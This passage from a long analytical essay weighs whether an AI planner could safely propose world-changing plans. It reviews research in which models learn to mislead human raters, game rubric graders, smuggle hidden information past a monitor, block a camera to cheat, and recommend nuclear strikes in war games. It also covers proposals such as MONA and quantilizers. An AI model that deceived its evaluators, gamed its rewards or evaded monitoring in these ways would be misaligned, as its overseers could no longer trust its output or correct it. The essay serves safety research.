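3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

In the second step, Bensinger applies instrumental convergence to plans rather than to the AI systems that make them. He thinks some successful plans would be harmless, but the vast majority would not. To apply this to AI, he also has to claim that current methods are on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilization of human geniuses. He admits that neither comparison fits real AI well. He argues that people are used to trusting plans because the plans are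 weak or because human brains made them, and he expects plans from powerful AI to have neither safeguard.

Critics pointed out that even if removing threats makes a plan more likely to work, it doesn't follow that most plans that work remove threats. That depends on how many plans of each kind exist and how someone samples them.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans for inventing fast emulation. In 1,000 ruthless plans, machines seize the world's factories and disable anyone who might object. The other 9,000 are restrained and leave people in charge. If half of the ruthless plans would work but only one in a hundred of the restrained ones would, there are 500 ruthless plans that work and 90 restrained ones.

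If every working plan is equally likely to come up, the chance of drawing a ruthless one is 500 out of 590, or 85 percent, although only a tenth of all plans are ruthless. If the planner has instead learned to plan as people do, and each restrained plan is a hundred times as likely to come up as each ruthless one, the chance falls to 5 percent. In a third case, the planner still favors restrained plans by the same factor, but the goal is so hard that only one of them works.

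| How the plan is drawn | Ruthless plans that work | Restrained plans that work | Chance of a ruthless plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every working plan equally likely | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| Restrained plans 100 times likelier | 500 | 90 | 5% |
| Restrained plans 100 times likelier, harder goal | 500 | 1 | 83% |

In general, the odds of getting a ruthless plan are the product of three ratios:

(ruthless plans ÷ restrained plans) × (success rate of ruthless plans ÷ success rate of restrained plans) × (likelihood of drawing a given ruthless plan ÷ likelihood of drawing a given restrained one)

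In the second row of the table this is 1/9 × 50 × 1/100, or about 0.06. Instrumental convergence is about the success rates, while the claim that AI planners resemble random draws is about the last ratio, so people can agree about instrumental convergence and still disagree about the danger. Nobody knows the real numbers. But a planner whose preference for restrained plans is strong enough for ordinary goals could still return a ruthless plan for a goal that almost no restrained plan achieves, and ending the acute risk period may be such a goal.

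Another critic thought the argument was nearly circular, because a typical short plan that achieves something superhuman would probably have people run an obscure program and follow its instructions, and that program would be a dangerous AI. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the account of how the plan kills everyone. He prefers to talk about sequences of actions because that makes it obvious why having people carry out the plan doesn't make it safe. The critic's version would still make dangerous plans easier to screen out, since reviewers could refuse any plan that has them run a program nobody understands, whereas they could hardly refuse every plan that gives somebody more resources.

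### Planners that learn from people

Developers build a planner by first training a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote, rather than by drawing plans at random. Some of Bensinger's critics therefore expect these models to pick up human habits of thought, and one considers them less alien than any real aliens would be. These critics also point out that every planner counts as a random draw under some weighting. We learn little from comparing a planner to a random draw until someone explains how an AI's weighting differs from a person's and why the difference would be deadly.

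Bensinger replies that an AI doesn't have to be like a human to predict humans, just as a weather model doesn't have to be like a cloud. If a text predictor ever became able to invent whole-brain emulation, he would expect its internal process to be complex and alien, and to just happen to be good at imitation. Defenders of imitation answer that training pushes the AI towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they consider a safe target, and that anyone who predicts disaster has to explain where training goes wrong.

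An AI that imitated people perfectly would produce only plans that people could have produced. It could still be very useful if it produced them ten thousand times faster, but they would include ruthless plans like those people have made throughout history. Developers now also train models beyond imitation by rewarding them for results, such as working code or a valid proof. The more of a planner's skill comes from those rewards, the less reason there is to expect its plans to resemble human ones.

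### Planning without aims

Bensinger calls it a misconception that AGI is dangerous because of something murky about "agents". Ngo objected that agents that try to achieve goals are exactly what worries him. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise built the argument of his 2022 report on power-seeking AI around "agentic planners" and excluded systems that only generate plans.

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system with no goals of its own could do almost the same thinking as a goal-directed one, if a person looked at the objective, decided what to do about it and asked the system for that. She also describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway,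 and nothing in those rules would lead it to improve itself or take over the house next door.

Grace wouldn't expect such a robot to find new and strange routes to its outcome either. That seriously limits it as a planner, since people would be asking it for a route they had not found. Her other suggestion is more promising. People could work out the strategy themselves and ask the AI for pieces of it, such as an inspection procedure or a tamper-proof chip design, so that no AI would be searching for whole plans by their results. This is close to the collaborations that Christiano expects. But many people who want an AI planner want one because they don't have a strategy.

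The disagreement affects what people would need to check. If the danger comes from the planner's aims, they could examine the planner and worry less about its plans once they were sure it had no aims. If the danger comes from the plans themselves, they would have to review the plans just as carefully even if the planner had no aims, or find a way to make it search a safer set. Yudkowsky's time machine and the random draw are both arguments for taking these precautions.

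### Short plans

Ngo also thought it might help if the planner could output only a short, high-level description of its plan, with no room for harmful details. Yudkowsky offered a perfectly safe example, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" It is safe because nobody had to work hard to find it. But he argued that a planner able to find a short plan that would really save the world would be powerful enough to do serious harm. He later made the same argument against pivotal weak acts.

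Some plans are hard to find but fairly easy to check. A planner might test a million sequences of diplomatic concessions against its world model and recommend one that fits on a page. Diplomats could check whether each concession was acceptable, fill in the details themselves, and stop if the other side behaved unexpectedly. They might still miss what the whole sequence would lead to. But a harmful plan would have to work through steps that looked acceptable to the people taking them, which is harder than hiding something harmful in ten thousand pages. Brevity helps much less with technology plans, because something like the design of a brain scanner won't fit on a page.

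### What current models recommend in a crisis

Language models already give strategic advice on request, and researchers have tested what the models recommend in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

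At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the game's random accidents turned it into all-out war.

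Some of the models' deception looked calculated. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once its actions reached the range where nuclear threats begin, 70 percent of them went further than it had signaled. Payne describes this as building trust and then exploiting it. But the game invited deception by asking for a signal and an action separately.

The rules also reward escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Threats against cities take full effect only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario the models are told that backing down will make allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first means certain destruction. Payne calls the complete absence of concessions "somewhat alarming", but it is less surprising in a game where conceding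 loses ground. As he says, 21 games are also too few for firm statistics, and the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in other ways too. The games are weak evidence of what the models would tell a real president. They are still a good small-scale illustration of Yudkowsky's argument, because the scoring favoured nuclear use and the models found that strategy without anyone having to give them a desire to use nuclear weapons.

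A simpler test is closer to the situation of a planner with human users. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise an invented country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys its opponent and wins at once with no risk of retaliation. Touchent varied how well Alpha was doing and asked each model 30 times in each case. Alpha can win only by launching when it is losing badly, but it will win without launching when it is far ahead. The table shows how often each model recommended launching when asked in English.

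| Model | Losing badly | Even | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

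The last column shows a small example of instrumental convergence. Alpha gains nothing from the launch except certainty, and in one run Claude Sonnet gave that as its reason, writing that launching "eliminates all uncertainty". But the models gave very different advice under identical rules, so the existence of an effective harmful option doesn't by itself determine what a planner recommends. Claude Opus behaved much like the planner in the invented example, nearly always recommending a launch when nothing else would win but never while another good option existed.

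Touchent also found that this restraint depends on language. With Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet's launch rate was 40 percent in English and zero in Japanese. In another test, with an English prompt, Sonnet recommended launching in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Moral considerations appeared much more often in its Japanese reasoning, although the prompt mentioned none. This supports the critics who expect models to absorb human attitudes from human text. It also suggests that those attitudes are a weak safeguard, since switching the reasoning language from Japanese to English more than doubled the launch rate.

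Touchent made the prompt deliberately amoral. He told the model that its leaders expected to win, did not mention civilians, and presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Several models refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

Models are much more cautious when there is nothing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varying the country that the model advised, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons, and no answer counted as correct. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of responses, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which had almost always recommended launching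 in Touchent's game. The two tests differ in many ways, most obviously in that Touchent's game rewarded a launch with certain victory.

Threats of nuclear force were more common, recommended in 8 to 22 percent of responses depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real military doctrines. Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human experts, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

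The models often contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who asked only once could not know this. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

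The benchmark's questions about arms control are more relevant to a treaty plan. GLM, a Chinese model, advised against cooperating in 72 percent of responses and Gemini in 69 percent, while GPT-5.2 advised cooperating in 56 percent. The models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few of these questions and let the models reject both options, in 14 of 24 responses they did so and proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

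## Building a planner that proposes safer plans

A planner's recommendations depend heavily on what its training rewarded. Developers shape most language models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Attempts at chess are easy to score by the result of the game. Nobody can carry out thousands of plans for ending the acute risk period to see which ones work, so the obvious substitute is to ask people which plans they would approve.

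### Rewarding plans that people approve

People approve good plans more often than bad ones, so training on approval improves plans, at least at first. But people will approve a bad plan if they can't see what is wrong with it. Once a planner has stopped making the mistakes that reviewers notice, it can raise its score by improving the plan in ways they can see or by making the remaining faults harder to see, and training rewards both.

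Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a model on approval. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to test each one. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers and paid the evaluators more for judging correctly.

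Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model with ratings of similar arguments and another with general ratings from a public chatbot website. For programs, they first watched the evaluators work and saw that they wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
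|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that evaluators could check only by running tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, and its mistake was easy to find.

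Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded them for being correct instead, the models became more correct and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward had caused the problem. The models were small, and the evaluators had minutes, while the reviewers of a treaty plan might have months. But Wen and colleagues needed an answer key to count the wrong answers that people accepted, and there is none for a treaty plan.

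Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a larger effect in a simulated shop, where an assistant helped customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature, training for customer satisfaction raised the rate at which it claimed the product did from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. When it knew the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. From the probabilities that the model assigned to different answers, Liang and colleagues concluded that it still mostly tracked the truth but no longer reliably reported it. The increase in the case with no information is more worrying for a planner, which will often have to say how a government would react without really knowing.

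### Checklists and stronger graders

More recent work gives an AI grader a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good answer must contain, to make approval harder to earn dishonestly. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this with research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They took research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The planner received only the goal, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plan using the goal and the requirements.

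Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70 percent of the time. But they chose the trained model's plans only 36 percent of the time when asked which plan was more feasible, and 44 percent when asked which was clearer to execute. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they no longer agreed with the assessments of a stronger model that Goel and colleagues used as a check. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

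They did not have anyone carry out the plans. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows how much that can matter. In that study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a research idea written by either an expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers who did not know which were which rated the AI's likely effectiveness at 6.0 out of 10 and the experts' at 4.8. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the experts' still scored 4.8. The final difference could be chance, but the fall in the AI's scores relative to the experts' probably isn't. A planner trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to write more ideas like the AI's.

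A better grader helps a good deal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. They then had three stronger models check the requirements that each model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its grader. With the weak grader, all three rejected 39 percent of these successes in medicine early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, most commonly accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. A grader making this mistake might accept a treaty plan that specifies who would inspect the chips but not how they would get in, even though both were required.

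Even a perfect grader can only check what is in the rubric. In the same study, strong models that used the rubric ranked the trained model's answers above the original model's, while strong models without it ranked them below. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Listing everything that a plan to end the acute risk period must not do would be much harder than listing what a medical answer should mention.

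A badly made rubric can also have requirements that a planner can guess from the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, found that this was true of between 12 and 34 percent of the requirements in existing collections of research goals, so a planner could earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They cut this to 3.7 percent by writing the question from a paper's goal and background, and the requirements from its methods and experiments. But this works only when somebody has already solved the problem and written a paper about it.

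Researchers commonly detect these failures with a second, stronger grader that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, describes using one every 20 training steps. Goel and colleagues point out that people who train the most capable model have no stronger model to use as a grader. They would need human experts, who can also be fooled.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

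Suppose people could instead train a planner on results, in a simulation or on smaller projects. The planner would then learn whatever leads to high scores later, including strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a compromise. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it works like this:

1. The AI takes one step, such as proposing how inspectors would find hidden chips.
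2. A reviewer estimates how useful the step would be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training rewards the step according to that estimate and ignores everything that happens later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the step that maximizes

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

whereas MONA favors the step that maximizes

reward now + reviewer's estimate of the step's future value.

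Suppose the inspection scheme contains an odd clause that, four steps later, helps the planner get a weak enforcement scheme approved. Ordinary training would reinforce the clause because of that later success. MONA rewards the clause only according to how good the reviewer thinks it is at the time, so the planner has no incentive to learn to include it, even if the reviewer doesn't recognize the trick.

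Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, then bad programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that scored lower during training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor that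 checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The third was a simple grid game in which the AI was supposed to push only one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An AI that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both blocks, while the AI trained with MONA didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the estimates of future value less accurate, the AI had to look further ahead to do well, but it could often still do so without cheating.

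MONA's safety depends on the reviewer's estimate being a prediction rather than an observed result. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried estimating a summary's value by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and seeing how it turned out, and the smuggling came back. Training a planner on simulated outcomes of its plans would cause the same problem. Using a prediction market for the estimate would also be risky, because traders might correctly predict a high score without revealing that it came from a trick.

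MONA does nothing about tricks that take only one step, and a planner that delivers a finished treaty has done all its work in one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. They recommend making each step no larger than people can judge accurately. This is easier with a research plan, which people can approve one experiment at a time, than with a treaty whose parts only make sense together.

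MONA also reduces performance somewhat. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA could hardly have learned such a move, because no reviewer would have seen its value in advance. A MONA planner could still exceed human ability, since people can often recognize a good idea that they would not have had. But if ending the acute risk period requires a plan whose value reviewers can't see in advance, MONA would train the planner not to suggest it. This loss is easier to accept for plans than for Go, because Go has a perfectly defined winner, while the scoring of plans can contain mistakes, and a baffling treaty clause is at least as likely to exploit one as to be brilliant.

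### Staying close to plans people trust

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed another restriction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her idea, the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the highest-scoring options in a set that people already trust. For a treaty plan, the trusted set might be all the plans that experienced diplomats would write, each weighted by how likely they are to write it. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score, keeps the best fraction *q* (the top 1 percent if *q* = 0.01), and draws one.

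A plan in the top fraction becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, and every other plan becomes impossible. For any plan, therefore,

chance that the quantilizer picks it ≤ (chance that a diplomat writes it) ÷ *q*

Multiplying each plan's chance by the harm it would do, and adding up over all plans, gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the trusted plans) ÷ *q*

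This holds however badly people design the score. Even if the score ranks every catastrophic plan at the top, the quantilizer makes catastrophes at most 1/*q* times as common.

If one in a million trusted plans would cause a catastrophe, then with *q* = 0.01 the chance of a catastrophe is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. But if people want a much more exceptional plan and set *q* to one in a billion, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,000, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1. Out of every billion trusted plans, 1,000 are catastrophic, and the quantilizer keeps only the best-scoring plan, which could easily be one of the 1,000. It probably will be if the score occasionally overrates dangerous plans by a huge amount.

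So a quantilizer gives good protection when people want a plan that one diplomat in a hundred might have written, but no protection for a one-in-a-billion plan. It will never propose a plan that no human would have written, because that plan isn't in the trusted set. People could add such plans to the set, but they would need some other reason to trust them. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a system loses the guarantee completely if it gives any chance to options outside the trusted set, because the set contains no information about how bad those options are.

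One in a million is also an optimistic assumption. Someone who asks experts how to stop an unwilling nuclear power from building a superintelligence will get some plans that could start a war. If one plan in a hundred would start one, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 already guarantees nothing.

The protection also weakens if people quantilize each step of a plan separately. Choosing each of three steps from the top 1 percent can make a particular sequence up to a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication, although MONA recommended working in small steps.

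Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what he wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score and did badly in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But imitating the human players worked slightly better than quantilizing in two of the games, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the third. The theory provides a guarantee for only one of the three games, and it is one where imitation did better. Real quantilizers also have to learn the trusted distribution from examples, and they don't learn it perfectly.

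*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that replaces the trusted people with several AI models. It assumes that some number of the models are safe, though no one knows which. The method favors outputs that enough of the models might have produced, and it can return nothing. People could use it when several companies' models can all write a decent inspection procedure. If only one model is capable of finding a certain plan, the method should usually return nothing.

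### Rewarding plans that nobody carries out

In 2023, a newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, proposed rewarding a planner for the quality of its plans, whether or not anyone carried them out. The planner would lose nothing when people rejected a plan. It would earn more by describing a terrible but effective plan openly than by disguising it, because only the description of an effective plan earns the reward. This would remove the pressure that Wen and colleagues found, provided that quality can be measured without relying on people's approval.

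A moderator objected that an AI which does nothing to end the acute risk period is just "a very expensive rock". While working out a reply, the proposer found a serious problem with the proposal. A sufficiently intelligent planner might suggest only plans that people would refuse to carry out, because those plans score highest, and it would then be as useless as the rock. People would naturally change their questions in response. For example, after seeing that the first plan for making two identical strawberries would kill everyone, they might ask for a plan that does it "without killing anyone". But if people keep choosing questions that rule out the high-scoring dangerous plans, a planner that optimizes for its future scores would benefit from influencing them. It could try to get them to ask the more rewarding questions again, or try to change the world so that the dangerous actions have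 already happened and no longer count against a plan.

MONA rewards each answer without regard to later ones, so it would help with this second problem but not the first. The author also suggested having the planner produce a series of plans, each with half the expected value of the one before. The best might score 100 and kill everyone, the next might score 50 and kill a few people, and a third might score 25 and kill nobody. The planner would get full credit for all three, and people would carry out the last. But a lower-scoring plan isn't necessarily safer. The plan that scores 25 could also kill everyone, only less efficiently. A quantilizer avoids this by starting from plans that people trust.

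### Limiting what the planner knows

People could also restrict the subjects that a planner knows about or plans for. Farquhar and colleagues mention an AI that manages a data centre's workload. Its operators define a range of safe settings and let it act freely within that range. They can do this because they know which settings are dangerous. Such a boundary is much harder to draw for an AI that works in the world at large, where there are many ways to reach any outcome.

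Yudkowsky told Ngo in their 2021 debate that any workable solution would probably consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, although he doubted that training would keep closely related abilities separate. Ngo argued that evolution did very little to make people good at science but a great deal to make them good at competing with each other, so it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of talent for science than one with that level of talent for taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that people who don't understand what the two skills have in common will overestimate the gap between them. He guessed that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be harmless at the level of a village idiot, and was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

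Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that planning skill transfers between subjects. They trained one version of their planner only on medical research goals. Its scores rose by 15 percent on machine learning goals and by 17.5 percent on goals from a broad range of other sciences, where it beat the version trained on those sciences. The training probably taught the model general habits, such as being thorough and specific, rather than new facts about machine learning. This suggests that developers can't make a general language model narrow just by training it further on one subject. But the model had already read about machine learning, so the result doesn't show that an AI that had never read about politics would learn politics from medicine.

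Developers could train the planner to refuse other subjects, but it would still be able to work on them, and people's safety would depend on the refusal. Leaving the knowledge out from the beginning would be safer but would cost more. Taylor suggested a different limit, in which a quantilizer stays close to trusted behavior in one sensitive area and optimizes more freely elsewhere. For example, this could keep a technology plan from interfering with governments while still allowing unusual engineering.

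Someone discussing the 2023 proposal suggested giving a narrowly superhuman planner the easier job of designing competitions, laws and fines that would make AI companies less inclined to race each other. Reviewers could probably understand such a plan and try parts of it. But designing an effective fine, like designing a treaty, requires much of the knowledge about people that a narrow planner is supposed to lack.

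## Whether people can judge a plan they could not have made

A planner is worth its risks only if it finds something that people could not have found. Yudkowsky thinks this requirement already defeats review. His argument, from his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can't already end the danger, a plan for ending it must use something they don't know. At the very least, they don't know that this sequence of actions leads to this result.
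2. A plan takes effect through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand.
3. Reviewers who lack the planner's knowledge therefore can't work out everything the plan would cause.
4. If they could, the planner would have to be much weaker than they are in that field, and it could not supply what they lacked.

He concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it. He considers such a plan another version of the pivotal weak act, which he thinks doesn't exist.

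Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could study a complete and accurate design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know that a liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when a compressor turns it back into liquid. Yudkowsky is most worried about plans that work on human minds, which people today understand about as poorly as people in the thirteenth century understood heat.

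### Lacking a fact and being unable to check it

Yudkowsky's third step doesn't follow from the first two alone. The reviewers must also be unable to learn the missing facts from the plan or to test them easily and safely. If someone built the air conditioner for them, thirteenth-century people could switch it on and feel it cool the room without knowing why it works. Someone who has forgotten a safe's combination also lacks a fact, but can check it within seconds of hearing it.

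Switching the machine on wouldn't show whether it has other effects. Around 1930, manufacturers adopted a new family of refrigerants, the chlorofluorocarbons, because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Engineers understood how the machines cooled the air, but more than forty years passed before chemists worked out that these gases destroy the ozone layer.

This example supports both sides. It shows that people who understand a design can easily miss a serious side effect. But it also shows that people can't trace all the effects of their own plans, so no human plan has ever met the standard in Yudkowsky's fourth step. Reviewers need only enough confidence that a plan won't be catastrophic. Even Yudkowsky doesn't ask for certainty, since he writes that he would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

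He thinks people can't get even that much confidence by reading a plan. The makers of refrigerants weren't searching for gases that destroy ozone. If instrumental convergence makes harmful plans more likely to succeed, a search for effective plans will find harm much more often than an ordinary engineer does.

### Is checking easier than finding?

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking a proposal is usually much easier than coming up with it, and he expects the same of alignment research. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one. A team of engineers needs years to write Instagram's code, but a user can quickly see whether the site works.

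John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from an unrepresentative set of problems. Many of the puzzles people think of first are in *NP*, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

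In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that his disagreements with Christiano stem from different views of how easy it is to check work. If checking were easy, people could safely delegate almost anything, and he doesn't think they can. He expects that if he closely studied the ordinary goods in his house, he would find most of them worse than they need to be in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought them. For example, a buyer can tell in the shop whether a chair is comfortable, but not what it will do to their back over five years, so manufacturers have little reason to get the ergonomics right.

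Software is also easy to check in some ways and hard in others. A customer who pays a contractor for part of an app can see whether it runs but can't easily see whether it has security holes. Tools exist for proving that code is correct, but to use them the customer has to state exactly what the code should do, which can take as much work as writing the code. Wentworth accepts that people can delegate work whose important properties are easy to check, but he doesn't think everything people need in order to survive is easy to check.

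In reply to the example about programs, a defender of Christiano's rule made the good point that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. Suppose a customer asks for a program that stops and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can reject it and ask for another. Reviewers could likewise reject every plan they can't follow and ask for one they can.

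I think this is the most useful idea in the debate for people who want a planner, because it changes what they ask for.

Having people reject any plan they can't understand works as long as they can understand at least one effective plan. If they can't, they will reject every effective plan, and the acute risk period will continue.

Following a plan is also easier in one direction than the other. Reviewers want a plan *p* such that

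for every situation *x* that could arise, *p* does no catastrophic harm in *x*

Reviewers can reject a plan after finding one situation in which it would cause harm, but they can't accept it just because they have found many in which it wouldn't. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to confirm a bug somebody has pointed out than to find it. A capable critic, human or AI, can therefore help reviewers by pointing out flaws for them to confirm. If the critic reports none, the reviewers still don't know whether the plan has any.

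### Three ways to be confident

Soares asked people to imagine that they are about to launch an AGI and believe, with at least 50 percent confidence, that it will end the acute risk period in a good way. He then asked why they believe it, and sorted the possible answers into three groups:

- They have checked the output. For instance, the AI only writes plans, and they have read this one and are sure that it will work.
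- They understand the AI's thinking well enough to know that it never considered killing anyone.
- They have run the AI on many similar tasks and corrected whatever went wrong.

Soares is pessimistic about all three. His example against checking the output is a plan that contains long strands of DNA, supposedly the code for a protein factory that can build other tiny machines. Reviewers would struggle to confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else. He also argues that a real plan is less like a story than a tree, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. It might tell people to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then design the factory. Anyone who approves that plan is approving decisions the AI hasn't made yet, and so still has to trust its thinking.

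The objection about trees is weaker if people run the experiments and bring the results back to the planner, because they can review each branch when they reach it. This takes time, and they may have to review a great many branches.

Soares thinks the least hopeless approach is to understand the AI's thinking, although developers train AI systems rather than design them and know little about what goes on inside. He is less hopeful about relying on experience with similar tasks, because he knows of no pivotal act with a safe smaller version to practise on, and he expects an AI clever enough for the real task to recognize when it is practising.

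He assumes that early AGI systems will be able to overpower the rest of the world. He admits that he can't picture a gradual transition, so he isn't well placed to judge where confidence could come from during one. Christiano expects a gradual transition. In that case, each new planner would be only slightly more capable than one people had already used many times, and experience would count for much more.

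### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case for review. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones, and even a hostile superintelligence could not get a false step past a checker that works correctly. People only have to check that the theorem means what they think it means.

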